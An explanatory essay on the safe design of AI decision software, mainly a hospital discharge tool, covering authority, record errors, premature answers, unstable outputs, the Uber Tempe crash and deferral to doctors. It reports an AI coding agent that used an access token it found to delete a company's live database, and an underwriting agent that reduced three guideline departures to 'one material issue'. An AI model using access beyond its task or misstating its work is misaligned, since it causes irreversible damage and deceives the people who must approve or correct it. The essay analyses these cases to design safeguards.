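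Bhadane and colleagues describe an invented application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million, which requires a senior underwriter's approval. The record lists three departures from the insurer's guidelines. An AI agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it based on the summary. The software accepts the approval even though the junior underwriter lacks the authority to give it. The summary is a separate problem, because even a senior underwriter who read only the summary would be relying on an inaccurate account of the case. The program should therefore keep the three original entries and show them to whoever approves the policy.

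AI agents make the difference between access and authority more important, because they may use whatever access they find. In April 2026, an agent working for a company called PocketOS deleted the company's live database. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the whole account, so Railway's system accepted the command.

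The agent had also misjudged where it was working. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, a copy of the system used for testing, and hadn't read the documentation. A model's explanation of its own mistake may be invented after the fact, so this is weak evidence about the cause. But nothing in the process required the agent to confirm which system it was about to change.

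Railway recovered the data. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, and the company has now extended this delay to commands from programs. The delay makes mistaken deletions reversible, but it doesn't prevent unauthorized ones. To prevent those, the token should have worked only on the test system, and any deletion of live data should have required its owner's approval.

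Authority also depends on the law. The US Department of Labor wrote to Michigan in September 2015 that a fraud finding required a complete investigation and "may not be made by an automated system", according to a later opinion in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If that was right, MiDAS would have lacked the authority to decide even if its facts were all correct. The Michigan agency's director replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. A program can enforce a table of who may decide what, but lawyers have to settle its contents before the system is switched on.

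### A complete file can still be false

A program can establish that a fact is in the file, where it came from and whether it agrees with the other facts but, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge, not that it is correct. If the software that reads a document records the wrong amount, every later check will use it.

Suppose a nurse attaches one patient's heart tracing to a second patient's record. Ten minutes later, a doctor with the right authority reads the tracing and finds it normal. The second patient has never had a tracing, but their record is now complete, current and consistent, and H1′ allows the advice.

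Matching entries in a file can also be misleading. If the hospital's system copies "no chest pain" from the first nurse's note into three other forms, the record contains four matching entries that all come from one observation. A better check uses a source that could have contradicted the note. The tracing machine could scan the patient's wristband, or the doctor could ask about chest pain again before signing. The people Michigan and Australia accused were an independent source, but both governments left it to them to correct the file, and some of them may never have seen the letter.

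The hospital can at least estimate how often its files are wrong. Each month, staff could compare a random sample of records with what the patients report and with the original test results. If they found a false entry that mattered in 6 of 200 records, then about 210 of the 7,000 patients whom the software advises to go home each year would be leaving based on a false entry. The hospital would know that it needed better wristband checks, but not which patients were affected.

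## Waiting until there is enough information

A patient's record can pass every context check before a useful test has been done. The hospital then has to choose between acting on the current estimate and spending time and money to improve it. Advice given now would be premature if the test is worth waiting for.

### What another test is worth

A test helps with a decision only if some result could change that decision. Suppose a test gives a reassuring result to 90% of well patients and 30% of seriously ill ones. A reassuring result is a third as likely in a seriously ill patient as in a well one, so it divides the odds of serious illness by three. A worrying result is seven times as likely in a seriously ill patient (70% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by seven.

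For a patient whose risk is 0.05%, even a worrying result would raise it to only 0.35%. That is still below the 1% threshold, so the software shouldn't ask for the test.

The case is different for a patient with a 1.2% chance of being ill. The table covers 820 such patients, 10 of whom are ill. A miss again counts as 100 reviews, and a test counts as a tenth of a review.

| Choice | Misses | Reviews | Cost |
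|---|---|---|---|
| Send everyone home now | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review everyone now | 0 | 820 | 820 |
| Test everyone, then review those with a worrying result | 3 | 88 | 300 + 88 + 82 = 470 |

Not counting the cost of the tests, testing saves the hospital 432 reviews compared with reviewing everyone, or about 0.53 of a review per patient. Economists call this saving the value of information. If each test costs more than that, the hospital should skip it and send these patients straight to the senior doctor.

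### Testing until the estimate crosses a boundary

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this with a series of tests. He was working on quality control in factories, where inspectors usually examined a fixed number of items from each batch. Under his method, called sequential testing, inspectors examine one item at a time and stop as soon as the evidence crosses a boundary for either accepting or rejecting the batch. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for a choice between two simple hypotheses, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

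The hospital could use 1% as its lower boundary and, say, 20% as its upper one. Between them, the software keeps asking for tests. Take a patient who arrives with a 10% risk:

| Reassuring results so far | Odds of serious illness | Risk | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | Asks for a test |
| 1 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | Asks for another |
| 2 | 1 to 81 | 1.2% | Asks for another |
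| 3 | 1 to 243 | 0.4% | Advises "can go home" |

Sending this patient home after two results would be premature. If the first result were worrying instead, the risk would rise to 44%, and the software would call the senior doctor without further tests.

Software that planned only one test ahead would never start testing, because a single reassuring result leaves the patient at a 3.6% risk, which is still too high for the advice "can go home". The software has to evaluate the whole series of tests. For 1,000 patients at 10% risk, a plan of up to three tests, with a review after any worrying result, takes about 870 reviews, compared with 1,000 if every patient is reviewed immediately.

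The arithmetic is correct only if the results are independent, so that among patients who are ill, or among those who are well, one result doesn't help to predict the next. Medical test results often aren't independent. Troponin can take hours to rise after a heart attack begins, so two blood samples taken ten minutes apart may both be too early to show it. If the second and third results only repeated the first, the software would report a risk of 0.4% when the patient's real risk was still 3.6%. Of 1,000 such patients sent home, about 36 would be ill, rather than the 4 the hospital expected.

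Even partial dependence between the results can change the decision. If each repeat divided the odds by only 1.5, the risk after three reassuring results would be 1.6%, and the patient should stay. The hospital can check the actual risk by counting how many past patients with all three reassuring results were ill. It can also make the results less dependent by spacing out the blood samples or choosing tests that fail for different reasons.

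### Models that answer too soon

A language model has no such boundary unless somebody adds one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a user supplies the facts gradually. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each one into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

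In one of the maths problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it has the melting rate will get three hours instead of the correct five.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the model got the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it got the whole instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. On the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of that gap may come from differences between the problems, since models may wait longer on some kinds than on others. But conversations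 continued after a wrong answer, so models that answered early had more chances to correct themselves, and they still did worse.

Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. They didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

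Li and colleagues also examined whether a model's own early replies mislead it. They replayed finished conversations with each earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers, but it also made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong. Early replies evidently contain both bad guesses and useful work, so a supplier can't solve the problem by deleting them all.

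### Asking before diagnosing

In medicine, a doctor can often get the missing facts by asking. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, used 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. They revealed each note to AI models in up to five stages, starting with the symptoms on arrival. Psychiatrists had marked the earliest stage at which a diagnosis was justified. A model received the next stage if it asked for more information, but giving a diagnosis ended the case.

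When the prompt simply asked for a diagnosis, most models gave one too early. In cases that called for more information at the first stage, GPT-5.4 requested it about a quarter of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 over half the time. Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made at the right stage.

A prompt that explicitly allowed the models to ask or abstain led to fewer premature diagnoses but many more missed ones. Even with the full note and permission to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered insufficient, so instructions to diagnose probably don't fully explain the premature diagnoses. That percentage is based on few cases, since only about one note in eleven was insufficient. The two psychiatrists also disagreed about sufficiency in roughly one note in ten.

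Models do better when the task clearly includes asking questions. *PSEBench* (2026) tested them on reports of patient safety incidents, including 1,362 with a missing fact, and gave them a command for requesting information. GPT-5.5 and most of the Claude and Gemini models asked roughly one question per case, as the task required. Medical models hardly ever asked. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, asked four or more questions in most cases but still rarely found what was missing.

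The number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of whether it has gathered enough information. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that in non-emergency cases, models that asked more questions tended to take better histories, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro asked noticeably few. But some models asked several questions and still scored badly. In one simulated interview in *DIPSY* (2026), Qwen3 235B kept asking questions that could confirm major depression and ignored answers that suggested a different diagnosis. Its diagnosis was wrong, yet it got full marks for having collected enough evidence to support it. In another interview, GPT-5.4 reached the right diagnosis but asked about uncontrollable worry after the patient had already described it.

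HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, contains 5,000 conversations and has a separate category for "context seeking". Its marking criteria were written with the help of 262 physicians. A survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), found that models were still unreliable at context seeking on this test, even though average scores had doubled within a year. Since then, even small models have come to score nearly as well on context seeking as they do overall. In *MedPsy* (2026), a model with about 4 billion parameters scored 72 for context seeking and 74 overall.

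OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a more capable model, GPT-5.5 Instant, failed less often to seek needed context than older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote answers to the same conversations. A separate panel of physicians made the comparison. OpenAI gives no figure for this result, and doctors writing to a stranger may ask less than they would in person. Still, it suggests that the strong 2026 models can ask for what they need in ordinary health conversations, though the psychiatric notes show that they often don't when a prompt demands a diagnosis.

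### Getting a model to wait

Training seems to work better than instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models on maths problems that arrived in pieces. The models first learned from examples to hold off answering, or ask for a specific fact, until they had everything. This training alone made them hold off too much. The researchers then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would if it had received all the facts in one message.

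Llama-3.1-8B's score on the split problems rose from 44.7 to 55.6 after the first step and to 71.7 after both, about the same as its original score when it got each problem all at once (71.5). The other models recovered between 75% and 100% of what they had lost. Four methods that didn't train the model, such as telling it to wait or having a second model check whether it was ready, helped little or made things worse.

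These simulated users always supplied every fact eventually. A hospital patient may never remember the name of a medicine, and a model trained this way has had no practice deciding what to do in that case.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompting models to ask for missing information improves their performance. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites an earlier study in which telling models to ask clarifying questions lowered their performance. But in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a more detailed prompt raised the scores of all four models tested on a professional version of HealthBench. The prompt told the models to identify missing information that could materially change the answer, ask focused questions when needed, and give useful guidance with their assumptions stated. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because good questions earn credit on HealthBench but not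 on a test of final diagnoses.

The hospital can also leave less to the model's judgment by listing the minimum information required for each kind of advice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends separating essential requests for information from useful ones before marking a model's answers. A model loses marks if it misses an essential request or makes it too late to affect the decision. For a patient with chest pain, a second troponin test might be essential and a full family history only useful.

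Such lists tend to grow too long, and in a hospital every unnecessary item would keep someone waiting. *Knowing When Not to Answer* specified which facts a model needed before it could answer in each of 504 test conversations. Eight people checked the lists and found a systematic fault: many included details that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. The researchers had to shorten the lists.

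Sometimes a provisional answer is better than none. While the second troponin result is pending, the software could display "Provisional: likely to go home if the 16:00 troponin is normal". The nurse could then arrange transport and the doctor could prepare the discharge letter. But a busy doctor might read "go home" and overlook the rest. The KMed test scored written answers, so it can't show whether staff would make that mistake. The hospital should therefore block the discharge until the result arrives rather than rely on the word "provisional".

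### Time limits and safe defaults

In an emergency, a system that keeps asking questions has in effect decided to delay treatment. The expected harm of waiting depends on how likely the patient is to be seriously ill. Suppose a two-hour delay for a seriously ill patient is as bad as five reviews. For a patient with a 1.2% chance of serious illness, the expected harm is 0.06 of a review. For a patient with a 44% chance, it is 2.2 reviews, which is worse than calling the senior doctor immediately. The software therefore needs an upper boundary as well as a lower one.

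Delay also affects other people. For the patients at 1.2%, the third test was worth about half a review. If waiting two hours for the result ties up a bed that other patients need that night, the delay could easily outweigh that benefit, and the hospital should send these patients for review without the test. Someone in pain may also answer a fifteenth question carelessly or walk out. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* limits how many questions a model may ask, partly because doctors have limited time.

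None of this is a reason to answer early and call the answer final. But a requirement to wait should specify when the waiting ends and what happens then. For the second troponin test, the hospital might write:

- Hold the advice "can go home" until the result is in the record.
- If the estimated risk goes above 20% at any point, send the case to a senior doctor at once.
- If the result hasn't arrived within three hours of the order, send the case to a senior doctor with a note of what is missing.

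The hospital can use its own records to choose the time limit. Suppose 95% of results arrive within 90 minutes and 99% within three hours. Among 1,000 waiting patients, a 90-minute limit would send about 50 cases to a doctor because of a late result, and a three-hour limit would send about 10. The longer limit avoids about 40 reviews, but the patients involved could wait up to another hour and a half.

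The default result matters more than the exact time limit. If the software showed "can go home" when time ran out, a lost blood sample would have the same effect as a normal result. Michigan's fraud system had a similar fault because it treated a missing reply as fraud. The care robot also needs a time limit. If the person on the floor hasn't answered within a short time, the robot should stop asking and call for help.

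## Getting the same answer to the same case

Even when a patient's record is complete and no further test is worth waiting for, the software's advice can change although nothing relevant about the patient has. The hospital could see such unstable outputs in three situations:

- Identical runs: the software processes the same record twice and advises "can go home" only once.
- Equivalent wordings: one nurse writes "chest feels tight", another writes "tightness in chest", and the advice differs.
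- Changing readings: a monitor sends a new heart rate every few minutes, and the advice flips back and forth with each small change.

Unstable answers are unfair because luck decides which patients get a review. They also let staff get around the threshold. If each run has a 30% chance of producing "can go home", a doctor who needs the bed and runs the software five times has an 83% chance of seeing that advice at least once.

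### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable piece, so the same input should produce the same answer.

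In practice, a large language model often gives different answers to the same case. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

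A server usually processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order of the additions, which can slightly change the results. When two possible next pieces of text are almost equally probable, that small change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. The hospital's software could therefore give a patient different advice depending on how many other requests the server was handling.

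Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 pieces of text, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers made the server always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

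Suppliers that run their own models can use this fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models. The fix would let an auditor reproduce the advice a patient received. But if "home" and "review" were almost equally likely, it would only make the software choose the same one every time, and that choice could be wrong.

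### How often repeated judgements disagree

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 50 invented cases, such as a twisted testicle or a blocked bladder, three times each in separate conversations. Urologists classified the advice as emergency care, a routine appointment or care at home. All three answers agreed in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the chatbot.

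The lowest figure was for Claude Opus 4.8, whose advice varied in 11 of the 50 cases. It advised less than emergency care at least once for 3 of the 25 emergencies. Kimi 3.0 did so for one, and the other four chatbots never did. The study was small and its cases were in Chinese, so it is weak evidence about which chatbot is best. But it shows that a hospital can't judge a chatbot's advice on an emergency from one run.

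AI agents can vary in what they do as well as in what they advise. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents order tests and medicines in a simulated record system and ran each task five times. With one small model at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the agent ordered anything. In 28 of these tasks, the runs differed in a medical code, a dose or the substance to measure. In 26, the agent ordered nothing in some runs.

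For 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same failing grade, so the grades didn't show the variation. At a temperature close to 0, the same model's orders varied in 11 of 21 tasks, but their medical content never did. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested only small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and they don't expect the rates to apply elsewhere.

Language models can also give inconsistent answers to legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 hard questions based on real cases and asked the leading models of the time which side should win. The models sometimes changed their answer when asked the same question again, even at temperature 0. Human judges are not fully consistent either. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that most judges decided pairs of similar cases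 the same way 60% to 80% of the time. This probably understates their consistency, because similar cases can differ in ways that matter. The hospital should likewise compare its software with its own doctors, who may also answer differently when they read the same case again.

### Equivalent wordings

A language model calculates its answer from the exact text, so a new wording changes the calculation even if the meaning stays the same. The model may also have learned to associate a writing style with a kind of patient or a degree of urgency.

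In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues measured how wording affects medical advice. They rewrote patient descriptions to sound more emotional or more uncertain, or to change or remove the patient's gender. They then asked physicians and five language models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. To rule out rewordings that had changed the medical facts, they looked separately at cases where the majority of physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewording.

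In those cases, the models' average accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points, while individual physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The models are now old, and the study doesn't establish why their answers changed. Nor does it prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent if physicians give the same yes-or-no answer to both. Still, the models evidently responded to something that mattered less to the physicians.

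In a more recent Google study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to calculate how often it would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 right answers in a row.

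| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. These rates are probably too low for everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People working alone and without tools got 91% of the original questions right.

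GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. In four tries at each question, it was right every time on 97.5% of questions and wrong every time on 2.1%, so running it again would rarely have revealed a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 varied more. It was right only some of the time on 6.4% of questions and wrong every time on 5.8%. Some of its failures were refusals to answer.

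### The crash in Tempe

In the most serious known case of harm from an unstable output, the output was unstable because the system's readings changed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what the system recorded.

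| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
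| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency and started a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, sounded a warning and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors had detected her 4.4 seconds before the system recognised an emergency. Each time the label changed, the system predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road.

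Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the system didn't brake while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator that the delay had begun. The car covered about 19 metres in that time. The system was also designed not to brake hard when that could no longer prevent a crash, so it didn't try to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

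Different requirements would have addressed each fault:

| Fault | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The label kept changing | If the label of an object on the road changes repeatedly, slow down until it settles |
| Each new label erased her history | Keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and use them to predict its path |
| The system did not expect people to cross there | Allow for a pedestrian crossing at any point on the road |
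| Braking waited for one second | Warn the operator and start braking as soon as a collision seems likely |
| The system did not brake hard to soften the impact | Brake as hard as is safe even if the crash is unavoidable |

The first requirement alone might have prevented the collision. The NTSB estimated that full braking about two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time, and the label had already changed several times by then.

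Uber later made changes that cover most of the other four. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The new software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

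### Requiring several runs to agree

The hospital could run its software three times on each record and show "can go home" only if all three runs give that advice. If each run has a 0.9 probability of giving it, and the runs are independent, the probability that all three do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. About 27% of such cases would then go to review, compared with 10% with a single run.

| Chance of "can go home" in one run | Chance that all three runs agree on it |
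|---|---|
| 99% | 97% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 30% | 3% |

The check mostly affects patients for whom the software gives inconsistent advice, and that advice is more likely to be wrong. But it would add about 170 reviews for every 1,000 patients in the 90% row. If a miss is as bad as 100 reviews, the check would have to prevent about two misses among those 1,000 patients to be worthwhile.

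The calculation fails if the runs make the same errors. Suppose the software always misreads the notes of 10 out of 100 seriously ill patients, and misreads the notes of another 20 of them 30% of the time. One run would send about 16 of the 100 home. Requiring three runs to agree before sending a patient home would reduce this to between 10 and 11, and requiring a hundred to agree would still send 10 home.

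Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested majority voting in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. They gave 22 OpenAI models 45 real descriptions of symptoms, ten times each. Following the majority of the ten answers lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on average, because a majority vote keeps a model's usual mistakes. One model, GPT-4.5, was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times on every case, so its consistency did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

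Sending a patient home only if every run answers "home" means following the most urgent answer. In Kopka and colleagues' test, this rule lowered accuracy by 6 points, mainly because the models already sent too many people to a doctor. It might still suit the hospital, since an unnecessary review lowers accuracy as much as a miss does. Following the least urgent answer raised accuracy by 4 points, but only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, too few to show that this would be safe.

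The hospital could learn more from its three runs by varying them. Gourabathina and colleagues took a majority vote of three runs for each description, and the models' answers still changed with the wording. If the hospital's software used a different wording of the notes in each run, this sensitivity would show up as disagreement between the runs. Varying the order of the information can help too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that a model asked to compare two texts may favour whichever comes first, and that repeating the comparison doesn't remove this bias.

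Using different models also helps, but the benefit is limited because they can fail on the same question. In one group of four question variants in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although most of them could answer the other three.

Another approach is to leave less of the decision to the language model. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that carries out written medical guidelines step by step. It was right in all ten runs for 47 of 50 cases. A model that read the same guidelines as a whole before deciding was almost as consistent, but it was right in all ten runs for only 43 cases. A version that relied on web searches changed its answer in 13 cases.

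Whatever method it chooses, the hospital should store the advice and reuse it until a relevant fact changes. This stops staff from rerunning the software until they get the answer they want. But if the stored advice is wrong, rerunning the software won't reveal the error, so a doctor who doubts the advice needs a way to send the case for review.

### Separate thresholds for switching on and off

Small changes matter most near a threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that estimates the probability that a written answer meets a marking criterion, with a cutoff of 0.5. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed, all on answers whose average probability was within 0.1 of the cutoff. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that models judging texts at temperature 0 changed their verdicts on about 40% of close calls, but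 on no more than 10% of items overall.

A thermostat avoids this problem by using two thresholds. It might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, so it doesn't keep switching around 20°C. The hospital's software could likewise withdraw the advice "can go home" when the risk reaches 1%, and restore it only when the risk falls below 0.8%.

| Time | Estimated risk | One threshold at 1% | Two thresholds |
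|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 0.7% | Home | Home |
| 14:10 | 1.1% | Review | Review |
| 14:20 | 0.9% | Home | Review |
| 14:30 | 1.1% | Review | Review |
| 14:40 | 0.9% | Home | Review |
| 14:50 | 0.7% | Home | Home |

With one threshold the advice changes four times in 50 minutes, and with two it changes twice. The gap between the two thresholds has to be wider than the usual random variation in the estimate, or the advice will still flip. The hospital also has to set both thresholds no higher than 1%, the limit it chose for risk. If the software withdrew its advice to send a patient home only at 1.2%, some patients would be sent home with a risk above that limit.

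The method's drawback is that two patients with a risk of 0.9% can get different advice because one was at 0.7% ten minutes ago and the other was at 1.1%. This is defensible if the earlier readings contain real information about the patients, but not if they are only noise. The hospital also needs a rule for a patient who arrives at 0.9% with no earlier reading. Sending that patient for review is the cautious choice, but it lowers coverage.

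### Smoothing over time

The software could also average several recent estimates so that one odd reading has less effect, but it would then respond more slowly to real changes. Suppose it averages the last four estimates, taken ten minutes apart, and a patient's risk jumps from 0.4% to 1.4%. The average rises to 0.65%, then 0.9%, then 1.15%, so the software withdraws its advice 20 minutes after the first high reading. A jump to 4% would push the average above 1% immediately.

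The hospital can avoid most of this delay by making the software quicker to withdraw "can go home" than to restore it. The software could withdraw it after a single reading of 1% or more, and restore it only when the average of the last four readings falls below 0.8%. Some patients would then wait longer because of a loose sensor, but no patient would go home because the software was still averaging in old readings.

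This is harder to do in a car, because the driver behind can crash into it if it brakes hard unnecessarily. Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. Uber therefore had reason to worry about false alarms. But after it removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in them at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

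## Handing the decision to a person

The hospital's yearly cost of 5,100 depends on the assumption that a senior doctor's review catches every serious illness. No doctor catches them all, and a tired one who trusts the software may miss many more. The hospital has to choose which cases its doctors review, and then make sure that their judgement improves the decisions.

### Which cases to hand over

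The simplest method is to hand over to a person the cases in which the system is least certain. This needs only the system's confidence estimates, but it ignores the consequences of a mistake. If the system estimates a 3% chance that a patient is ill, it is 97% confident that the patient is well, so a rule to defer below 90% confidence would let it send that patient home.

An organisation can also divide cases by what is at stake. For example, UNESCO reserves life and death decisions for people, and a company may require a manager's approval for large purchases. An auditor can easily check such a rule, but people must then decide every high-stakes case, including the many with an obvious answer. The hospital's 1% threshold takes both risk and stakes into account.

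Neither method considers whether the person would do any better than the machine. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a system can learn this from past cases, if the records contain both the right answer and an expert's decision. Researchers call the approach "learning to defer", and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to earlier work by Madras and colleagues. If all mistakes are equally bad and the expert's time costs nothing, the system should defer whenever

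chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the system is right

Suppose the hospital's software and doctors have these records with two kinds of patient:

| | Software right | Doctors right | Errors per 100 if the software decides | Errors per 100 if doctors decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 70% | 60% | 30 | 40 |
| Chest pain | 95% | 99% | 5 | 1 |

If the software handed over the cases that are hardest for it, the doctors would get the dizzy patients and make 10 more errors per 100 than the software would have. Handing over the patients with chest pain instead would prevent 4 errors per 100. Doctors can do better than the software even on cases that are easy for it, because they know things that are not in the record, such as whether the patient looks grey and sweaty.

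Mozannar and Sontag also argue that engineers should train the predictions and the deferral rule together. If they train the predictions first, the model can't adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 patients have chest pain and 400 are dizzy. The software in the table would make 150 errors if it decided every case. A second version, trained mainly on dizziness, is wrong about 20% of both groups and would make 200. But if doctors take the patients with chest pain, the second version and the doctors make 86 errors in total, compared with 126 for the first version and the doctors.

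Handing some decisions to a person can reduce errors even when the machine is better on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used eye photographs that several doctors had checked for damage from diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and an algorithm about 4%. Assigning each photograph to doctors or the algorithm, based on estimates of how likely each was to get it wrong, lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, so leaving those to it would give doctors more time for the rest.

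To do this, the hospital would need records of what its doctors decided about the same patients without seeing the software's advice. Such records go out of date as staff come and go, a problem that *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses. Research cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) deals with missing records and limits on each expert's workload. But Raghu and colleagues combined decisions that doctors and an algorithm had made separately, and doctors may decide differently when they know a machine has sorted their cases.

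### A trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence from real use comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either this standard procedure or one that used AI.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They first read the images without the program's marks, then looked again with suspicious areas marked if the score was 8 or higher. Radiologists always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more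 tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the final results, including interval cancers, which are found between two screenings.

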